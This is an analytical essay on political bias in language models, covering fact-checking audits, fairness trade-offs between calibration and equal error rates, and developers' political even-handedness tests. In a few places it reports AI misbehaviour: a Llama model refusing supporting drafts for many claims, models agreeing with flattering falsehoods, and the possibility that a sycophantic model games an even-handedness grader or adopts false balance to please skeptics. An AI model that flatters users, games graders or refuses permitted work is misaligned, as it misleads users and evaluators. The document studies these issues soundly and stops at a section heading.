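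Party labels have had small and inconsistent effects in open models. In a secondary test, AlDahoul and Zaki added "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" to profiles posting 552 politically neutral claims. The later stages of training made two 70B models relatively more doubtful of the Republican profiles, by at most about 2.6 percentage points, and made OLMo-2 32B relatively more doubtful of the Democratic ones. They compared these shifts with the models' earlier behavior but not with how often each party's supporters are right.

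Favorable opinions can also affect factual answers. In an audit of four models, *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports that GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek agreed more with flattering falsehoods about world leaders they rated more highly. The link was weaker for falsehoods that attacked a leader, some of which DeepSeek censored. Every agreement was an error, but a test made up of falsehoods can't show whether the models' expectations were wrong on average, because a judge who expects good news about a competent leader will believe more of the true praise as well as some of the false.

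A system can also treat two sides differently while gathering evidence. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that has Llama 3.1 8B draft an imaginary article about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble the draft. They asked the model for supporting drafts and, separately, for refuting ones. It refused to write at least one supporting draft for 94 of 500 claims, but refused refuting drafts for only 2. The refusals involved claims such as "5G causes COVID-19".

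About half of the documents the system found depended on which kind of draft it used, but the final verdicts hardly changed. Asking for supporting drafts moved 4% of claims from "refuted" to "supported", and asking for refuting ones moved less than 1%. The system's score against professional fact-checks fell slightly with either kind of one-sided draft. The experiment concerns which evidence the system collects, so it doesn't measure the system's priors or how much weight it gives a document. It also compares support with refutation, not left with right. The refusals would disadvantage one party only if that party's claims triggered them more often, which the researchers didn't test.

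*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also uses professional fact-checks as the standard. The researchers asked 15 models, now mostly outdated, to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without help, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a 0-to-1 measure that weights all six ratings equally. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o but lowered the scores of Google's models.

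GPT-4o got the best score, 0.90, when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls the improvement striking. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the system retrieved the right article more than 95% of the time, so the models mainly had to find the matching article and copy its rating.

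The prompts named the person who made each claim, so the models could use a prior about the speaker. The researchers never swapped the names, so the overall scores do not show whether the models would have rated a Democrat's claim differently if a Republican had made it. The sources cited by the GPT search models leaned left, even without counting PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the citations were to sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers generally credible. DeVerna and colleagues do not establish whether the lean comes from the models, their search tools or a link between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the cited outlets with equally reliable ones that the models did not cite.

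An earlier audit, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later updated with models from 2024), partly made such a comparison. Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at 0.50 with ratings by human experts. For the 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from the model's. This accounts for real differences between the sides, since experts rated left-leaning sites in the sample higher on average. Seven of the nine models still favored left-leaning sites.

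This result is stronger than it first appears. A model that knows little about individual sites should keep its ratings close to the average. Suppose experts give left-leaning sites 0.8 on average and right-leaning ones 0.6, and a cautious model goes only half as far from the middle, giving 0.75 and 0.65. Compared with the experts, that model will seem to favor the right. The audited models favored the left despite this effect. But the experts' ratings are only a substitute for the share of a site's stories that are true, so if the experts are biased, the comparison is too. The audit also tests only the models' priors, because the models saw a web address and no evidence about any particular story.

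In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared their verdicts with NewsGuard's. The models rejected 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. But among the sites it rates as reliable, they rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist and left-leaning ones.

This pattern may be evidence of bias, but a calibrated judge with a single threshold can also produce it, as the fact-checker did when she rejected all of B's true claims and only a tenth of A's. If right-leaning sites are less often reliable, a model that can't determine a site's reliability from its homepage would also reject more of the reliable right-leaning sites. Loru and colleagues compared equal numbers of sites from each side, but this doesn't remove the effect, because a model with a lower prior for right-leaning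 sites would still apply it to each one.

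## Why equal error rates and calibrated confidence cannot both hold

A calibrated judge often cannot avoid unequal rejection rates like those for reliable news sites. When two groups have different base rates, a judge who makes any mistakes has to choose between calibration within each group and certain kinds of equal error. The best-known proofs came from a debate about criminal defendants, but they also apply to claims.

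### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's figures partly support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended.

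Both sets of figures can be right because the base rates differed. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the data contained too many reoffenders, which had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the share of high ratings that were right but hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

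Smola and Smola recount that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that these definitions could not all hold at once.

### What a threshold implies about mistakes

Error rates are calculated from verdicts, so they depend on the confidence threshold for accepting a claim, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For example, a fact-checker who uses a 90% threshold treats one wrong acceptance as equal in harm to nine wrong rejections.

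In criminal justice, by contrast, missing a reoffender may be worse than flagging someone who would not reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that it is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. A court that followed those ratios would flag anyone whose risk is above 28%, or even above 6%, which would include a defendant of average risk from either racial group. Anyone who rejects that policy must think that wrongly flagging people is worse than these estimates imply.

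### The proof for two sources

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the central theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. For claims, its three conditions are:

1. The judge's probabilities are calibrated within each source.
2. True claims get the same average probability whichever source they come from.
3. False claims also get the same average probability whichever source they come from.

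The second and third conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from verdicts to probabilities. Under the theorem, a judge can meet all three conditions only if the sources have equal base rates or she predicts perfectly.

To see why, let *x* be the average probability she gives to true claims and *y* the average she gives to false ones. If she is calibrated, the probabilities she gives to a source's claims must add up to the number that are true. For example, 100 claims rated at 90% add 90 to the total and contain 90 true claims, and the same holds for every other rating. Her average probability for a source therefore equals its base rate *p*:

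*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

Half of A's claims are true and a tenth of B's, so

A: 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5, or *x* + *y* = 1

B: 0.1*x* + 0.9*y* = 0.1, or *x* + 9*y* = 1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 8*y* = 0, so *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. She has to give every true claim 100% and every false claim 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and she would have many solutions, such as giving every claim the base rate.

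The table shows the averages for the fact-checker who considers both the source and one document, and for her colleague who ignores the source.

| Average probability given to | A's true claims | B's true claims | A's false claims | B's false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and document | 82% | 45% | 18% | 6% |
| Document only | 72% | 72% | 12% | 12% |

The colleague meets the second and third conditions but fails the first. His probabilities for A's 1,000 claims add up to about 420, although 500 are true, and his probabilities for B's add up to about 180, although only 100 are true. The fact-checker meets the first condition and fails the other two. Publishing probabilities instead of verdicts would not let her meet all three, because the proof does not depend on a threshold. B's publicist could still complain that B's true claims get an average probability of 45% while A's get 82%.

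The same proof applies to a judge whose error rates match at every threshold. The probabilities she assigns to true claims then have the same distribution, and so the same average, for both sources.

Asking for only approximate equality doesn't help much either. Suppose the fact-checker stays calibrated, but we let her averages for the two sources differ by up to 5 percentage points. The equations still require her to give B's true claims at least 89% on average and its false ones no more than 1.25%. One document doesn't give her enough evidence to come close to that. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove more generally that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

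### The same conflict in verdicts

Chouldechova proved a similar result for verdicts. It uses precision, which is the share of accepted claims that are true:

**share of false claims accepted = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × share of true claims accepted**

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, rearranged, with the judge's acceptance as the evidence. The odds that an accepted claim is true are the prior odds multiplied by the share of true claims she accepts and divided by the share of false claims she accepts. If two sources have different prior odds but she has the same error rates on both, her precision has to differ between them.

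If the fact-checker accepts every claim with one document, her error rates are the same for A and B, but her precision is 90% for A and 50% for B. To reach 90% for B while still accepting 90 of its 100 true claims, she would have to cut her false acceptance rate for B from 10% to 1.1%, accepting only 10 of its 900 false claims.

Based on ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched its error rates for white ones, 70% of the Black defendants with a medium or high rating would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white ones. A judge who knew this would have had a reason to treat the same rating as more serious for a Black defendant.

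Some of ProPublica's critics thought it had set the cutoff for a risky score too low. Chouldechova found that the error rates differed at every cutoff, including the higher one the critics preferred, although precision was about equal at cutoffs of 4 and above on the ten-point scale.

She also calculated how the difference could affect sentencing. If a judge gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high-risk score, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve more time on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The average difference is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the added time. With ProPublica's rates and an added year, that is about 11 weeks.

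### Calibrated probabilities with equal verdicts

Kleinberg and his co-authors place all their conditions on the probabilities, and Chouldechova places all hers on the verdicts. Neither theorem rules out a judge whose probabilities are calibrated and whose verdicts have equal error rates, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. The fact-checker did this by luck when her threshold was 30%.

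*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the conditions under which equal error rates and calibrated confidence can both hold. At a threshold of 90%, the fact-checker has to accept true claims at 81 times the rate at which she accepts false ones. Source B's claims already needed a likelihood ratio of 81, and equal error rates apply the same requirement to Source A's. (A second condition, on the claims she rejects, is easy to meet here.) One document can provide a ratio of at most 9, so she could equalize her error rates only by accepting no claims.

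Two documents are enough. So far she has looked for a second document only when a claim came from B. If she does the same for A, the 500 claims from A that have a first document split into 410 that have a second, each 99% likely to be true, and 90 that don't, each 50% likely to be true. She accepts the 410 and rejects the rest. Now she rejects 19% of the true claims and accepts 1% of the false ones from each source, using calibrated probabilities and a single threshold. If a wrong acceptance counts as nine units of harm and a wrong rejection as one, the harm from her mistakes about A's claims also falls from 500 to 140.

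But her precision still differs, at 99% for A and 90% for B. She also gives A's true claims an average confidence of 86%, compared with 74% for B's. B's publicist could complain about those averages, though no longer about her error rates.

Real evidence rarely divides this neatly, so Reich and Vijaykumar start from the most accurate scores available and make them less precise, partly at random, until the verdicts have equal error rates. When they applied this method to COMPAS, the racial gap in error rates disappeared and the scores remained calibrated.

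They also tested a version on US survey data about who could pay their rent, mortgage and bills, aiming to give creditworthy people the same chance of a loan regardless of education.

| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 80% | 66% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated scores, equal approval | 73% | 73% | 0.532 |
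| Sensitive information left out | 60% | 52% | 0.591 |

Equal approval helped the less educated applicants at the expense of the more educated ones and cost the lender about 3%. Leaving out sensitive information was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a related problem in medical predictions. An ordinary model for predicting edema was well calibrated for both sexes, but removing information about sex with one method made the model overestimate the risk for one sex by about 7 percentage points.

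### Giving up part of the demand

A judge could also try to equalize only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that this is sometimes compatible with calibration, again measuring errors by average probabilities. Their method withholds information about randomly chosen members of the group that the judge predicts better. With up to two documents per claim, the fact-checker could ignore the documents for a random third of A's claims and rate those claims at 50%. This would lower the average probability it gives A's true claims to B's 74%.

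That would make her worse at judging A and no better at judging B. With only one document, even this wouldn't work, because if she ignored every document from A, its true claims would still average 50%, above B's 45%. Pleiss and colleagues call their own solution unsatisfactory, because few people would accept a coin toss deciding whether a court or a doctor considers the facts of their case. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) instead proposes varying how much information the judge collects about each group. This seems much better for fact-checking, where somebody can usually look for another document.

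Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the conflict is less severe in practice because few people need exact equality. When they allowed precision and both error rates to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, many combinations of rates became possible for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

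Their results on real data are more mixed. In employment data with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, a suitable selection existed whatever share of people was selected. But for a Ukrainian exam with base rates of 4% and 11%, none existed, although the gap was only about 6 points. The identity uses odds, so a small gap between base rates can have a large effect when the rates are near zero. In diabetes data with a gap of 45 points, suitable selections existed, but only when they covered 5 to 10% of the patients. Selecting so few people misses most people with diabetes in both groups, which keeps the groups' error rates close.

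Bell and colleagues also searched for these selections using the true outcomes, which a real judge doesn't have. They showed that fair selections existed, but not that anyone could have found them in advance.

A selection can also pass their test for bad reasons. Suppose the fact-checker accepts the two-document claims from both sources, plus a random half of A's 90 claims that have only the first document. Her error rates for A and B then differ by 4.5 points and her precision by 4, so she meets all three demands within the tolerance. But she meets them by accepting 45 claims that are no more likely to be true than false.

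Other researchers change what the judge has to equalize. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition weaker than calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. However, Spanning does not guarantee that a rating of 80% means 80%. Someone who cares more about equal precision than equal error rates can keep calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method for producing verdicts with equal precision and shows that small calibration errors have a limited effect. If the probabilities for each group are off by at most 3 percentage points, the groups' precision will differ by at most 6.

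### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

If no judge can meet every condition, some of them may not be requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using an example about coins. Each person gets a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label, states that chance, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as expected from their labels.

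| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrongly predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |

The predictor is calibrated in both rooms, but it fails the other ten conditions on Hedden's list, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in Room 2 because the coins there are harder to predict. Nobody has treated the people in Room 2 unfairly, so Hedden concludes that none of those ten conditions is necessary for fairness.

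The example refutes the view that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. They may still matter, and Hedden accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness. He also doubts that calibration guarantees fairness, since a calibrated judge could be unfair in other ways.

*People are not coins*, a reply by Hertweck and three co-authors (summarized in Hertweck 2023), argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness conditions. One relevant difference is that a coin's label contains everything anyone could know before the toss, but a fact-checker who has found only one document could look for another. If she rejects most of B's true claims because she stopped looking, her unequal error rates reveal a problem she could fix, whereas nobody could improve the predictions in Room 2.

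The legal scholar Deborah Hellman suggests comparing the ratio of the two error rates across groups. If a judge often accuses innocent people and rarely misses guilty ones in one group, and does the reverse in another, the judge may be weighing the harms differently for each. Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof. COMPAS looks suspicious by this test, because its false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants and half of it for white defendants. But the evidence can be weak when base rates or the difficulty of the cases differ. When the fact-checker asked for one document from A and two from B, the ratio of false acceptances to false rejections was 1 for A and about 1/19 for B, although she weighed the harms identically. The ratios also differ in Hedden's rooms, where they are 3 and 1.

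Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we don't think miscalibration alone makes a decision unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. An employer might, out of ignorance, overrate applicants from two universities by different amounts. The employer's judgments would be inaccurate, but many people would want to know more before calling the process unfair.

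Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to the usual reason for valuing calibration, that a calibrated score means the same thing for members of every group. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. For example, the fact-checker gives all of B's documented claims 50%, although those about sport are true far more often than the rest, so the rating means something different for B's sports reporter than for the reporter's colleagues.

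Calibration within every possible group would require perfect prediction, because someone could always define a group containing only the judge's mistakes. Hu argues that error-rate comparisons face the same difficulty when people use them to decide what fairness requires for an individual.

This is a good reason not to treat calibration by source as a guarantee of fairness to each reporter, but a weaker reason to give up calibration. Nobody can tell which of a judge's decisions are mistakes before learning the answers, whereas the fact-checker can see that a claim is about sport. It's reasonable to expect her to use such distinctions if she has enough past cases to estimate the rates.

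Sometimes group membership is the only useful information. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabeled coins. Every coin in one room has a 10% chance of landing heads, and every coin in the other has a 30% chance. A predictor who refuses to consider the room can't be calibrated within both. Hedden would rather let the predictor consider the room than give up calibration, and that seems right for a source with B's record.

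### What carries over from defendants to claims

The complaint about COMPAS is strong because a person who would not have reoffended can lose his freedom partly due to what similar people did. B's honest reporter can make a similar complaint. If the fact-checker sets her threshold at 80% and looks for only one document, she rejects every true story from B, including those the reporter checked carefully.

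B as an organization has a weaker complaint, because it is responsible for its own record. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz, 2022) uses "unfairness" to mean presumptively wrongful discrimination, and the fact-checker's use of B's accurate record hardly fits that definition.

Equal error rates are easier to approach for claims than for defendants, as long as true claims leave enough evidence and someone has time to find it. A defendant can't prove today that he won't commit a crime next year. But a claim about last year is already true or false, so B can often answer a rejection by producing another document, and the fact-checker can change her verdict.

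Rejecting B's true claims also gives B less reason to be careful. With one document, the fact-checker accepts 90% of A's true stories and 10% of its false ones, a difference of 80 percentage points. With one document and the 80% threshold, she rejects all of B's stories, so the difference is zero. An editor at B who pays for better reporting gets no more stories accepted until B's record improves enough to change its prior. If the fact-checker looks for a second document, she accepts 81% of B's true stories and 1% of its false ones, and the difference is 80 points, as it is for A.

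Her rejections could even stop B's record from improving. If she archived every rejected claim as false, then with one document and the 80% threshold, her archive would list none of B's claims as true, although 100 in every 1,000 were. Her prior for B would then fall below 10%, and B would need still more evidence the next time. She can prevent this by marking unconfirmed claims as unresolved and investigating a random sample of them thoroughly enough to estimate how many were true.

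## What tests of political even-handedness reward

Political questions rarely have agreed answers, so developers who test their models for political bias seldom calculate error rates. They mostly give a model requests from opposing sides and compare its responses. A model can pass such a test by treating people fairly, but on some questions it could also pass by misstating the evidence.

### Paired prompts

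Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a swap test that changes the political side of a request. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, a tester asks a model to argue first that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include writing essays, stories and jokes, identifying research that supports a position, and judging how good the evidence for it is.

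The model answers each prompt separately. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both answers and scores them on three criteria:

- Even-handedness is high if both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives measures how often the model includes caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals measures how often the model declines to help.

In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The small differences near the top mean little, partly because only Gemini and GPT-5 ran without the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. Opus 4.1 included opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of responses. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

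Newer Claude models have similar scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

Anthropic compared its grader, Sonnet 4.5, with two other models on whether pairs were even-handed. GPT-5 agreed with it 92% of the time and Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as judging an accurate answer to be biased.

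According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude sometimes disagreed as graders. GPT-5 passed some pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because one side had received much less help. Claude's grading seems better, since a polite non-answer still refuses the request.

Because the grader compares the two answers with each other, a model that enthusiastically agreed with every user could score well on even-handedness. It would score badly on the opposing perspectives measure, but Anthropic reports that score separately and treats even-handedness as the main result.

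### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A grader can catch this kind of flattery more easily if it scores each answer separately, as in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the most charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

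GPT-5 thinking, the grader, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five things:

- User invalidation is dismissing the user's viewpoint in a way that goes beyond factual disagreement, such as putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation is repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression is presenting political opinions as the model's own.
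- Asymmetric coverage is emphasizing one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- Political refusal is declining to discuss a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI also created reference answers to show what it considers objective, and used them to write the grader's instructions and check the grader's scores. Even the reference answers don't score zero, so a low score is better evidence of improvement over an older model than of the absence of bias. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, also graded its own answers, so it may have missed biases it shares.

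OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

### Equal depth and equal confidence

Whether these criteria are compatible with calibration depends on the question. Suppose a tester asks a model to argue that taxing inheritances is just, and then that it is unjust. The answers may mention facts about who inherits and how much, but the disagreement is mainly about what people deserve and what parents may pass on. There is no record of which side was right, so a calibrated judge has no reason to favor either. If the first answer develops three arguments and the second lists a few bullet points, the model has handled the second request worse.

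Suppose the tester then asks the model to evaluate the evidence that human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and next the evidence that natural causes did. The model can be equally polite and thorough both times. It can explain in detail how the sun and volcanoes affect the climate, and why scientists don't think they account for the warming. But its conclusions should be far apart. (A pair about whether coal or nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity would raise the same problem, and there the lopsided evidence would please more conservatives.)

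The two statements about warming can't both be true, so a judge's probabilities for them can't add up to more than 100%. If she is equally confident in both, she can give each at most 50%. A test might contain 100 such pairs, each with exactly one true statement, and the better-supported statement might be the true one in 95 of them. A judge who gives the better-supported statements 95% and the others 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475. A judge who gives every statement 50% scores 0.25, no better than someone who hasn't looked at the evidence. The second judge is calibrated across all 200 statements, because half of them are true, but badly miscalibrated on the better-supported ones.

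The table applies each criterion to a calibrated model that is equally courteous and helpful to both sides.

| Criterion | Inheritance tax | Causes of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: even-handedness | no penalty | possible penalty for unequal strength of evidence |
| Anthropic: opposing perspectives | lower score if the model writes the one-sided essay it was asked for | lower score for stating a well-supported finding without a counterargument |
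| Anthropic: refusals | no penalty | no penalty |
| OpenAI: user invalidation | no penalty | no penalty, since factual disagreement is exempt |
| OpenAI: user escalation | no penalty | no penalty |
| OpenAI: personal political expression | no penalty if the model attributes the arguments to others | no penalty unless the grader mistakes a finding for an opinion |
| OpenAI: asymmetric coverage | no penalty, since the user asked for one side | no penalty if the grader decides that only one view is legitimate |
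| OpenAI: political refusals | no penalty | no penalty |

The criteria for refusals, invalidation and escalation mostly concern tone and willingness to help, so a calibrated model can satisfy them on any question. Anthropic's even-handedness criterion covers qualities a model can fairly equalize, such as depth and engagement, but also strength of evidence, which it sometimes can't. To make the cases for natural and human causes of warming look equally strong, a model would have to exaggerate the evidence for natural causes or omit some of the evidence for human ones. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage avoids this problem by exempting questions without several legitimate viewpoints, but the grader must then decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

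A few questions like this could matter when scores are so high. If 5% of Anthropic's pairs had lopsided evidence, and the grader failed every calibrated answer to them, a perfectly fair and accurate model would score 95% and could reach 100% only by becoming less accurate. Without knowing which pairs each model failed, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 97% is better than one that scores 94%.

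A grader who compared only conclusions would also fault the fact-checker for rating A's and B's documented claims differently, even though she gives both documents equal weight. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) mentions a related difficulty, that the quality of data may differ between political viewpoints, as research comparing misinformation across parties suggests.

Many questions mix facts and values. Whether the Affordable Care Act reduced the number of uninsured people is a factual question, but whether the result justified the cost is partly a matter of values. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposes that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of just presenting both sides. Such a model could give a one-sided answer about whether the law reduced the number of uninsured people and a balanced answer about whether it was worth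 its cost, and a grader could judge each answer by a suitable standard.

### False balance

False balance means presenting a well-established finding and its rejection as similarly credible. Critics of journalism have long complained about it. A model might learn it from a grader that rewards equally strong evidence for both sides, or adopt it to please a user who doubts the science.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested the second possibility on three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The questions were about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the user was neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. Cheon collected 135,000 responses and measured how often they used wording that asserted the consensus, hedged or suggested false balance.

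None of the models generally responded with false balance. On climate change, strong skepticism nearly tripled Llama's rate of assertive wording, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose by less than half as much, and Mistral's hardly changed. Llama's increase went beyond style, since a separate judge, shown matched pairs of its answers, picked the one written for the skeptic as more assertive 64% of the time.

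This is reassuring about false balance but not about calibration. A stranger's doubt is very little evidence about the climate, so it shouldn't noticeably change a model's confidence in either direction. Llama may have been explaining the consensus more fully to someone who questioned it, which would be sensible, but counting words can't distinguish a fuller explanation from a change in confidence.

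The pattern also varied by subject. When the user was skeptical about the subject, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. In conversations about climate change with five rounds of growing skepticism, by the end Llama asserted established facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. A test that uses one short prompt at a time, as Anthropic's does, would miss such changes. The three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters each, so the largest chatbots may behave differently.

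### Approval from both sides

Some researchers let the public decide what counts as neutral. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, acknowledges that people may find a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased.

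Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality in terms of public approval. For each issue, they divide people by their position on it and measure how much each side approves of an answer. They discard any answer if another is at least as popular with both sides and more popular with one. Among the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They call this maximum equal approval.

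The researchers tested the idea on 20 US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers, with 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced one with a paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale where 0 is strong disagreement, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 is agreement.

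| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and people liked it only slightly less than an answer that took their own side. These results are encouraging, although 0.60 is nearer to the midpoint than to agreement. Grok's ordinary answers were almost equally popular with both sides, but another answer was usually more popular, so equal approval alone isn't much of an achievement. On abortion, conservatives'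 approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all.

All 20 issues were about values, and Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't the same as truth. Suppose instead that one group is right about a factual question and the other is wrong, and that three possible answers get these invented ratings:

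| Answer | Approval, correct group | Approval, mistaken group |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Correction with a patient explanation | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| False balance | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No answer gets higher ratings than another from both groups, so all three remain eligible, and false balance wins because the two groups rate it equally. Stray and colleagues expect that people would object to misleading arguments, which would push the neutral answer towards the facts. That may happen, but the objection would have to be strong to change the result. If the correct group's approval of false balance fell to 0.40, the gap between the groups would be 0.20, still smaller than the 0.35 gap for the patient explanation. False balance would lose only if the correct group's approval fell below 0.25, which corresponds to disagreement.

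The result also depends on how the researchers measure balance. They mention an alternative that compares the lower of each answer's two ratings and picks the answer where it is highest. With approval of false balance at 0.40, this rule would choose the patient explanation, whose lower rating is 0.50. The choice of rule made little difference on the 20 value issues, but it could matter much more on factual ones.

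Stray and colleagues' best argument is that few political disputes are purely factual. People who disagree about a fact often disagree about which sources and methods to trust, and a group that feels excluded may stop listening to any shared source. They also reject the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, since such a model would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. But these points support explaining the evidence patiently, which a model can do without pretending it is evenly divided.

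### The Washington Post's test

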